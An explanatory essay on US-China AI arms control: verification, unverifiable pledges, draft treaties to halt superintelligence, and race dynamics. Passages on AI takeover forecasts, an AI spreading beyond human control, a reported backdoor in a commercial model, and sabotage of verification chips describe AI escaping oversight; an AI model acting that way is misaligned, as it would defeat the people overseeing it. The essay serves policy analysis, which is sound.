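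Governments don't always use the ideas that come out of unofficial talks. Kahl recommended that the two countries write a shared classification of AI failures and incidents, but in September 2026 their governments created an incident channel without one.

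## Can pledges that nobody can verify restrain anyone?

Neither the Lima statement on nuclear weapons nor the pledge Bessent described after Shenzhen lets either country check what the other is doing. Inspection is the usual remedy, but governments often refuse it, sometimes even when they have nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers an explanation.

### The price of being watched

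Arms races cost both sides money, so both would gain from a deal that preserved the balance of power without an arms race. Coe and Vaynman think such deals fail because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The familiar explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. In their model, a state that lost nothing by being inspected would always accept enough inspection to make a deal work, however tempting the banned weapon was.

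Monitoring under an agreement must catch cheating often enough to deter it without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose a state gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if it is caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. Its rival's satellites and spies provide a 30 per cent chance, and each site the state opens to inspectors adds 10 percentage points, so it must open three. Suppose also that each open site reveals one unit of military secrets, and that the rival would attack if it learned more than two. No deal is then possible, because opening enough sites to deter cheating would lead the rival to attack. If a better inspection method halved what each site revealed, three sites would reveal only 1.5 units and the deal would work.

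During the INF Treaty negotiations, American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept them at their own plants. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

After the Gulf War of 1991, nobody found a way to inspect Iraq's weapons programmes without endangering Saddam Hussein. The office that hid the programmes also protected him, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but obstructed visits to the office and to Saddam's palaces, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between verification and Saddam's security,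 there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to know, since Washington had other reasons to want him gone.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build in plain view, so spies and newspapers were enough to check the limits. Aircraft came from factories that also served civilian customers, so telling military work from civilian work would have required intrusive inspections. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have exposed how weak its forces were. Military AI is similarly hard to distinguish from civilian work, and it is also invisible from outside.

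### A human in the loop, seen from outside

Suppose an officer must approve each target that an AI system recommends. In an eight-hour shift, the officer would have 96 seconds for each of 300 recommendations, but less than ten seconds for each of 3,000. A human is "involved" in both cases, and a rival watching the resulting strikes could not tell which case it was seeing.

China's published wording has a similar loophole. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a white paper of November 2025 in which China calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons under human control. A commander who switched on an autonomous system and then stopped supervising it could still claim to be responsible for what it did. Germany used such a loophole in the First World War. Before the war, governments had banned poison gas only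 when it came from projectiles, so the wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres.

To check whether officers really decide, an inspector would need the system's logs, which record how long officers take and how often they reject a recommendation. But an officer might approve 99 per cent of recommendations because the system is very good or because he has stopped thinking about them. The best test would be to slip in some wrong recommendations and see whether the officer caught them. However, a rival could learn from the logs how many targets the headquarters can handle in an hour, and from the test which false targets its officers accept. Both would be useful to the rival in a war, so no army is likely to share them.

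The inspector's findings might not last either. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state can change its software after the inspectors leave, far more easily than it can build another missile. Continuous monitoring devices would catch such changes, but they might also report a routine update just before a conflict, which the rival could mistake for a breach.

In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation is harder to sustain the longer cheating goes unnoticed. If a rival notices cheating at once, cooperation requires a 0.4 chance of another round. If the cheat has ten rounds before anyone notices, the chance must be about 0.91. If nobody ever notices, no chance is high enough, and a state will keep its promise only if it has its own reasons to.

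### What successful arms control has needed

Lamberth and Scharre draw their conditions from more than a century of attempts to limit weapons. States must want the limit, which depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising they think it is. The limit must also be feasible. It needs a clear rule that states are able to keep, a way to verify compliance, and as few necessary participants as possible. Here is how three possible AI commitments measure up:

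| Condition | Humans decide on nuclear use | Humans take part in major military decisions | Advance notice of very large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Little military value lost** | Yes, leaders want to keep this power | Doubtful, since speed can win battles | Some loss of surprise, but no limit on building |
| **Clear rule** | Fairly clear | No agreed text | Clear, until better methods make the threshold obsolete |
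| **Ability to comply** | Yes | Hard in fast combat or when communications fail | Yes, if governments can compel their companies |
| **Ability to verify** | Almost none | Almost none | Partial |
| **Few countries needed** | Yes, the nuclear powers | No, many armies use AI | Yes for now, but more as chips spread |

The nuclear pledge works mainly because it requires so little. Historically, too, arms control has most often succeeded with weapons that aren't especially valuable. The pledge is also a poor guide to what might come next. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls nuclear use "a class of one" and expects neither country to give up AI's advantages in any other military field.

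Lamberth and Scharre argue that compliance depends heavily on fear of retaliation, citing a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. That fear can't deter a breach that nobody would see, and retaliation can also follow an accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint both sides had shown towards cities collapsed. An autonomous weapon that malfunctioned could end a pledge on human control in the same way, because the victim couldn't check whether the attack was really an accident.

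### Promising only what serves you anyway

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by not bargaining. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce the Lima statement, because each had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. They recommend that the new dialogue work the same way, with the two countries exchanging methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither adopting a safeguard merely because the other had. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Cheating hardly matters under such an arrangement, because a country that skipped its own safety tests would put itself at risk.

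But if each country would have acted anyway, it isn't obvious what the talks add. Suppose a safety measure costs a country 5, saves it 4 in expected damage, and saves its rival 3. Neither country would adopt it alone, but each would be 2 better off if both did. Measures like this one require an agreement rather than parallel action, and an agreement brings back the temptation to cheat.

Talks can still help by making safety measures less burdensome. If exchanging testing methods cut the burden in this example from 5 to 3.5, each country would adopt the measure out of self-interest. Sheehan would probably give even an adversary a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Americans could also learn from China. Chinese officials have spent years running a compulsory registration and testing system for AI models, and Americans could borrow parts of it without copying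 its censorship.

Talks might also change what each side believes about the other. Much of the drawback of testing is lost time, which seems worse to a government that thinks its rival isn't testing. Sheehan expects officials to find out whether it is by asking detailed questions, because it often becomes obvious whether the other side has worked seriously on a risk. The aim is confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions. This is plausible, but experts can understand a danger and still work for a government that ignores it, as the Soviet scientists who made anthrax weapons did. Sheehan accepts that parallel action might not be enough as the technology advances.

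### Pressure first, limits later

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, wants real limits eventually, but thinks that China would not keep an agreement made now and that nobody could verify one. Before the May summit, McGuire estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States and argued that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. In McGuire's view, Beijing would then find even modest limits on American AI worth having, and would be more likely to comply because it would fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

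This plan has a weakness on each side. A larger American lead would make inspection more dangerous for China, since Washington could do more with whatever it learned, and would give the United States less reason to accept limits. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that a country expecting a lasting lead gains little even from a deal that only requires each side to announce its largest training runs. McGuire answers that the limits on American AI would be modest, but modest limits might not win China's consent. The talks survived when Washington tightened its chip controls in November, but China has so far shown no sign of being more willing to accept limits.

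### Would only one side cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg reject limits altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and agencies would make American companies comply. China is behind in both models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They also consider verification close to impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They would rather deny China the chips, tools and talent it needs.

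This argument is partly right. The United States is the more open society, with a free press and companies that answer to courts, so it would find a secret breach harder to hide. Coe and Vaynman describe the same imbalance between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the argument applies to treaties and laws, and the Shenzhen pledge is neither. A president could ignore it without breaking any American law, and Chinese officials would have no more chance of finding out than Americans would if China ignored it.

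The history is also less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. They use Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles to show that arms control fails, but they also say that the other powers knew about the violations and did nothing, which was a failure to enforce the treaty. Coe and Vaynman quote British and French officials who thought the inspections had worked while they lasted.

Restrictions on China's access to technology are also hard to enforce. Dodge and Hochberg themselves mention three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. So the United States has to detect cheating whether or not it signs an agreement.

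In the Heritage Foundation paper *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) takes a milder line, doubting that guardrails without verification or enforcement would do much to constrain China. Harding would judge Beijing by whether it keeps its earlier promises, and notes that the soybean purchases it promised in May had only just picked up by early September. That is a reasonable standard for soybeans, which anyone can count, but it provides no evidence either way about a promise concerning what happens inside a command centre.

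### The same suspicion in Beijing

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thinks the two countries can compare testing methods and name emergency contacts while they compete. Xiao sees the obstacles as more political than technical, so governments should avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. Xiao also says real progress probably needs a minimum of mutual confidence, a more cautious position than the title suggests. An article in China-US Focus explains that Chinese diplomacy usually treats trust as a condition for cooperation, whereas Western governments expect cooperation to build trust. If so, Sheehan's view that trust is unnecessary may be harder to accept in Beijing than in Washington, although the article adds that the nature of AI is beginning to change Beijing's attitude.

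Zhao (2020), in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*, reports that many Chinese specialists doubt nuclear verification would catch cheating by the more technologically advanced party and fear that inspectors would spy. When China declined to endorse the Seoul text on military AI in 2024, Zhao told the South China Morning Post that Beijing was extremely wary of specific commitments that might tie its hands, according to APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

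Each side therefore thinks the other is better placed to cheat, the Americans because China is more secretive and the Chinese because America is more advanced. Zhao also warns that Chinese leaders can't be seen to start arms control talks under American pressure, which is a serious problem for McGuire's plan. Zhao would begin with limits that each country can check from outside, using its own satellites and other intelligence. Meanwhile, Chinese officials could watch the mock inspections that Americans use for training, to see how a country can admit inspectors and still protect its secrets.

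### What outsiders can check

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI to watch from outside. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and the electricity supply gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site drawing 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them, which could cross the 10²⁶ threshold in about a month. But neither the photographs nor the power supply would show whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or working for an intelligence agency. A developer could also split one training run among several sites.

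The operators' records would settle more of these questions. Daley imagines an agreement in which both countries declare training runs above a set size in advance and a joint body compares the operators' records with lists of chips. Neither side would have to stop building. But the records might also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, and AI itself makes such secrets easier to extract from harmless-looking data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that a technology that improves monitoring can make arms control harder if it also improves espionage.

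Daley describes a vicious circle. A country that fears spying shares less, the missing information leaves doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Scientists can't determine how much doubt is acceptable. In the past dispute over inspections for a nuclear test ban, the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgement.

Governments can also test models that companies have released. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download them and look for dangerous abilities without permission. Chinese testers have less access because leading American models are mostly closed. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Such tests can reveal a weak safeguard or a dangerous skill in the released version. They can't rule out a dangerous skill,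 because better testers might still find one, and they reveal nothing about models that a company or an army hasn't released.

Exchanging test methods would show each government how well the other understands a risk. Both could test the same open-weight model and compare scores. If one team got the model to break into 70 practice networks and the other only 40, the second team would learn that its tests underestimated the model. But neither would learn whether the other used its best tests on its own secret models. Where sharing the tests would reveal too much, Sheehan suggests that officials discuss their general approach instead.

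AI chips could one day provide evidence of how they were used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design that seals a small security processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip. The processor produces statements about the chip's work that others can verify. In principle, these could confirm that a training run had followed agreed rules without revealing the model.

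Each country would fear that the other had built in a secret way around the rules. Such fears are already common. Xiao mentions that a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build its own security processor, and that every device contain both and lock itself if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged and inspectors examined one in every thousand devices produced, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of the sabotaged ones.

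The main gap would be chips outside the system, including those already in use. Governments would have to register large stocks of these chips and rely on intelligence agencies to find hidden stocks. Even a complete register of large stocks would not reveal what someone did with a stolen copy of a model on a few unregistered chips.

Chinese scientists have studied a similar verification problem for nuclear weapons, despite Beijing's suspicion of inspectors. In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described an AI system for telling real warheads from decoys, based on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists had jointly proposed more than a decade earlier, according to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025).

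None of these methods would show whether an officer had really made a decision. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting things that outsiders can see instead. If governments feared swarms of small autonomous drones, for example, they could ban all armed drones below a certain size, including those flown by remote control. A rival could check that rule by examining a captured drone, without seeing its software. But armies would have to give up many weapons that nobody was worried about, and both countries would probably find it much easier to make a vague promise about human involvement.

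## Are small steps too slow, and do they help or hinder a treaty?

A vague promise does some good if governments have decades to make it firmer. Many supporters of a treaty think governments have only a few years. They add that some ways of limiting AI will disappear in the meantime, and that rivals have little reason to hold back while each believes it could win outright.

### Slow measures and short forecasts

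Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who had just joined OpenAI's board, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American armed forces. The chance is "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). Christiano puts the chance for the next year alone at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

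Other researchers expect more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil still saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, within three years, AI systems would speed up AI research so much that ten years of progress would take months, even without more chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50 per cent.

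AI companies have already handed over some of this research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

Past measures look slow beside these forecasts. The last column of the table shows when each would arrive if governments had started it in September 2026 and moved at the same pace:

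| Measure | Start | Result | Years | Same pace from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US-Soviet hotline** | First suggested, 1958 | Opened, 1963 | 5 | 2031 |
| **Incidents at Sea Agreement** | Proposed, 1968 | Signed, 1972 | 4 | 2030 |
| **Notice of exercises, then limits on forces in Europe** | Helsinki, 1975 | CFE Treaty, 1990 | 15 | 2041 |
| **Brookings-Tsinghua talks, then the Lima statement** | First round, 2019 | Lima, 2024 | 5 | 2031 |

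If Christiano is right about the next three years, all four would come too late. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date, only the European limits would be too late. But Erdil thinks it is as likely to arrive before then as after.

Nuclear arms treaties were also slow to negotiate. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, the INF Treaty six and START I nine, and each dealt with weapons that both sides already knew how to count. If talks on an AI treaty began now and took as long as START I, they would end in 2035.

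Governments moved much faster when their leaders badly wanted a result. The idea of a hotline made no progress for four years, but after the Cuban Missile Crisis the two governments went from an American proposal to a signed agreement in six months. In 1991 Gorbachev answered Bush's nuclear cuts in eight days. The AI incident channel took four months from the Beijing summit to the September agreement, though its workings are still unsettled. The forecasts are therefore a serious problem for plans that rely on building trust over a long series of meetings, but less of a problem for measures that a leader could order at once.

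### Options that disappear

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what governments would need if they decided to restrain AI, and which of those things they might no longer have by then. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The question also matters to governments that don't want a halt, because they would need much the same equipment and information to slow or steer AI.

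Restraint is easiest before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model has to watch some large data centres, whereas once the model exists, it may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

The developer also could not reassure a rival by deleting the model. Training leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett points out that nobody can prove they are all gone. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Governments would have almost no chance of recovering a stolen copy.

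Christiano has a similar worry about theft. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his argument that laboratories should stop improving their training methods until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still developing, and the American laboratories could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw it going wrong.

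Several other losses would be hard or impossible to reverse:

- Better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by somewhere between 3 and 60 times a year. Nobody can make researchers forget them.
- Developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites, which would let them avoid rules aimed at large ones.
- Most AI chips now sit in a fairly small number of big data centres, but smuggling, government stockpiles and ordinary sales could scatter them too widely to trace.
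- A few factories make nearly all advanced chips. If more countries learned to make them, inspectors would have many more places to watch.
- As businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI, voters may refuse to accept limits on it.

Barnett thinks some political obstacles are easier to undo. For example, AI companies could lose influence, and a government that refuses inspections today could accept them later. But nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, or which model will be the first to pass a dangerous threshold, so governments could lose the option of restraint and find out only afterwards.

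Barnett wants governments to record where chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. Companies would have to report dangerous abilities and serious incidents. Washington and Beijing would tell each other where their main data centres are and how far their models have advanced. None of this would limit what anyone could build, so Barnett is in effect arguing for small steps, but different ones from those taken in 2026. The main results of that year, a hotline and a pledge about military decisions, would preserve hardly any of the options on the list.

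The argument is weaker if methods improve anywhere near 60-fold a year, because a limit on computing power would then soon fail, no matter how early governments adopted it, unless they also restricted research. A treaty's supporters therefore have to show that governments could restrict research too.

### A race that somebody could win

Repeated exchange gives a state little reason to hold back if it expects to win everything in the next round. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why governments might see superintelligence this way. The first country to build it might be able to neutralise its rival's nuclear forces, or the rival might fear that it could. To prevent this, a government might attack first, or skip safety work to get ahead. Each side may also misjudge how close the other is to superintelligence, because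 nobody can count AI the way they count missiles.

The danger is real even if no decisive advantage exists, because a government that believed in one would act as though the next round were the last. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could still protect nuclear forces, and others who expect spies to erase any lead.

But the argument assumes that the winner would control what it had built. Suppose the first country to build superintelligence gains 100 and its rival loses 100, but both lose 1,000 if the AI escapes control. If one country races alone, the chance of escape is 10 per cent. If both race, they are equally likely to win, but they cut corners and the chance rises to 15 per cent. One country's expected results are then:

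| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0 | −190 |
| **Country races** | −10 | −150 |

Each country does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. This is Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which reassurance works. But if a government thinks racing alone carries only a 2 per cent chance of escape, it would expect to gain 78 by racing against a rival that held back, so it would race however much the rival reassured it. With these figures, it would match a rival's restraint only if it put the chance above about 9 per cent.

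Leaders' beliefs about the risk of losing control of AI therefore matter as much as their promises. Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins suggests he thinks the risk is low. A technical briefing that raised his estimate could do more for restraint than another declaration, and so could evidence that the rival isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see less secrecy than during the nuclear arms race and little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they think Americans could start a real race by insisting that one is under way. However, China might be racing in secret, and an outsider would struggle to rule that out.

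Rendall and colleagues also recommend joint safety research, a small step that doesn't depend on future rounds. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has reason to share what it learns about preventing that. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if every other initiative fails. But it would have to succeed quickly, and people who want a halt consider that unlikely.

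### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a halt is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also from MIRI. It contains a full treaty text. Existing AI could stay in use, but work towards superintelligence would stop, perhaps for decades, until researchers knew how to control it. The main terms are:

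- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips.
- Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. They check by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.
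- The United States and China run the agreement through an executive council, which can amend it only by consensus.
- Members may impose sanctions on a country that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. If sanctions fail, they may disrupt the project by other means.

The treaty's upper limit on training compute would be a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in South Korea's rules. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times that limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could not be corrected afterwards.

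A limit on training would not last without the research ban. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 hidden chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If methods improved threefold each year, then three years later the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 67 days. The draft relies partly on governments being able to keep track of the people who can do the banned research, since there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. This was more reassuring in November 2025 than it is now, because as AI takes over more of the research, governments will learn less about it by interviewing researchers.

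Leaving the treaty would also be unusually hard. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties on six months' notice and was then free to build what they had banned. Under the draft, a departing country must give a year's notice and spend that year handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. It would still face sanctions or sabotage if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms make sense if one secret project could endanger everyone, but they require a great power to give up the freedom to withdraw easily before it knows whether the agreement works. The inspections would also raise Coe and Vaynman's problem, because military data centres would have to be open to the rival in some form.

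Scher and colleagues admit most of this. They say the treaty would sacrifice benefits, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create openings for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify accepting all these drawbacks. A reader who thinks the chance is much lower, or that safety research will catch up, can reasonably disagree.

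The treaty's own staged path begins with confidence-building measures. Scher and colleagues call the path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates. The United States and China had done only a little of it by December 2026:

| Stage | Main steps in the draft | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | A leaders' declaration, a promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI cyberattacks, tracking of chips | Lima statement on nuclear use, but no cyber promise and no shared tracking |
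| **Two** | Secure channels, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems, advance notice of large training runs | Incident channel agreed, but no reports or notice |
| **Three** | Talks on limits, trials of ways to verify how chips are used | Not started |
| **Four** | The treaty takes effect | Not started |
| **Five and six** | Researchers solve the safety problems, then build superintelligence under safeguards | Not started |

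So far, the two governments have taken the steps that reveal least. A rival learns almost nothing about chips or AI training from a declaration or a telephone line, but would learn more from yearly reports and notice of large training runs. The no-first-strike promise would also be difficult, since groups like Volt Typhoon prepare for such attacks.

Others want global measures that are less drastic. Rendall and colleagues list a proposal by William MacAskill, of the Oxford research group Forethought, for a global convention to govern an "intelligence explosion", the runaway improvement that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks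 worldwide* (2026).

Guterres said in September that isolated pauses would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them and they applied unevenly (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Yet he suggested beginning with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)), so his framework could exist without any limit on training. It may also lose momentum because he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

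### Foundation, substitute or standby plan

Small steps could be a foundation for a treaty if they produce something its negotiators can use. The incident channel could supply trained duty officers and agreed examples of dangerous events. Exchanges of testing methods could train people on both sides to evaluate models. Advance notice of large training runs would be even more useful, because companies and governments would have to agree on how to count computing power and keep records of it. Once the two sides had agreed on its wording, the Shenzhen pledge would give negotiators a sentence to cite.

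The historical evidence that small steps help produce treaties is mixed. The Stockholm rules may have helped prepare for the INF Treaty, but decades of yearly reports have not brought inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. A small step doesn't lead to a treaty unless governments want to take the next one.

Small steps could also become a substitute for a treaty, because a leader can point to a hotline and tell worried voters that the government has acted. The 1963 partial test ban is the best example. It reduced fallout, so people had less reason to demand a comprehensive ban, and countries did not sign one until 1996. That treaty still hasn't taken effect. But the dispute over inspections also hindered a comprehensive ban, and without the partial ban there might have been no ban at all and a lot more fallout.

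On AI, small steps have shown little sign yet of weakening demands for a treaty. Christiano's lectures and Guterres's call both came within two months of the September agreement. But two months is a short time to judge by, and some officials seem to want small steps instead of a treaty. Kratsios welcomed dialogue but ruled out any drift towards global governance, defending the small step partly by promising that it would go no further. The Carolina Principles, which discourage rules written for AI, may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than the channel is.

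A third possibility is that small steps and draft treaties go unused until a shock makes leaders willing to adopt them. Leaders did not take up the idea of a hotline until the Cuban crisis made it urgent. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is a closer parallel. By the end of September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention that requires states to give early warning of nuclear accidents, and it took effect in October. Negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines the agency had published in 1985.

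The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Experts had been publishing designs for an AI incident channel since at least 2024, and about ten weeks after the attack the two governments agreed to set one up. This was the mildest measure available, and a worse incident might have led them to adopt a stronger one.

Shocks can also destroy agreements. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the vote never took place. Leaders are more likely to cooperate after an event that looks like a shared accident than after one that looks like an attack. An incident channel could help because it gives the responsible government a chance to explain what happened before its rival decides whether it was an attack.

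The larger difficulty is that a shock might come too late. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. By the time a shock comes, few good choices might remain. Barnett describes a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, on ways to stop an AI system that has spread beyond human control. The options include shutting down the global internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to knock out electronics on the ground. Both would do enormous damage, and Barnett notes that either might fail, for example because some data centres have shielding.

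A standby plan would therefore need a trigger well short of catastrophe, such as an AI system that can carry out most AI research without help. Governments would also need to do some of the work in advance. If they had already registered AI chips, they could freeze large training runs within days of a decision. Without a register, they would first have to find the chips, which would give the owners time to hide them. Delegates to a convention on an intelligence explosion would likewise need to meet before it started. If they met only afterward, they might have a few months to settle questions that took the SALT negotiators years.

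### The risks of holding out for a treaty

Supporters of small steps reply that no treaty is on offer. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any interest in one, and even the people who drafted one see no political will for it. Refusing a hotline in protest would not change that, and would leave the two governments without a way to explain an accident in the meantime. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects small steps, but few treaty supporters do. Scher and colleagues, for example, include hotlines in their list of things to do now.

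A failed negotiation can do harm too. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted American bombs destroyed first, while the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs. Each took the other's terms as proof of bad faith. Talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, and two decades passed before countries seriously tried again. If AI talks failed in the same way, the next serious attempt might come after both Erdil's and Christiano's dates.

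Governments may also rush to act before a ban begins, as they did before the test pause of 1958 and the CFE Treaty. Barnett warns that countries expecting limits on AI might stockpile chips, which would make the limits harder to enforce. This is a reason to start counting chips before negotiating limits on them.

Patience also has a diplomatic advantage. Patel concludes from the conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo that Americans should stop antagonising China if they think they will need a global treaty. This advice contradicts McGuire's plan to tighten controls first and negotiate later, and it fits the Stag Hunt better, because a government that already fears its rival is racing will probably see new pressure as confirmation.

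Perhaps the strongest reply is that a treaty would need people and methods that hardly exist. Someone would have to inspect data centres, tell a training run from ordinary use, and recognise a dangerous ability that a developer was trying to hide. Scher and colleagues recommend training such people now and running trial inspections with satellite pictures and public records, work that can start without a treaty. But governments can lose this expertise quickly, as the upheaval at the American testing centre in 2026 suggests.
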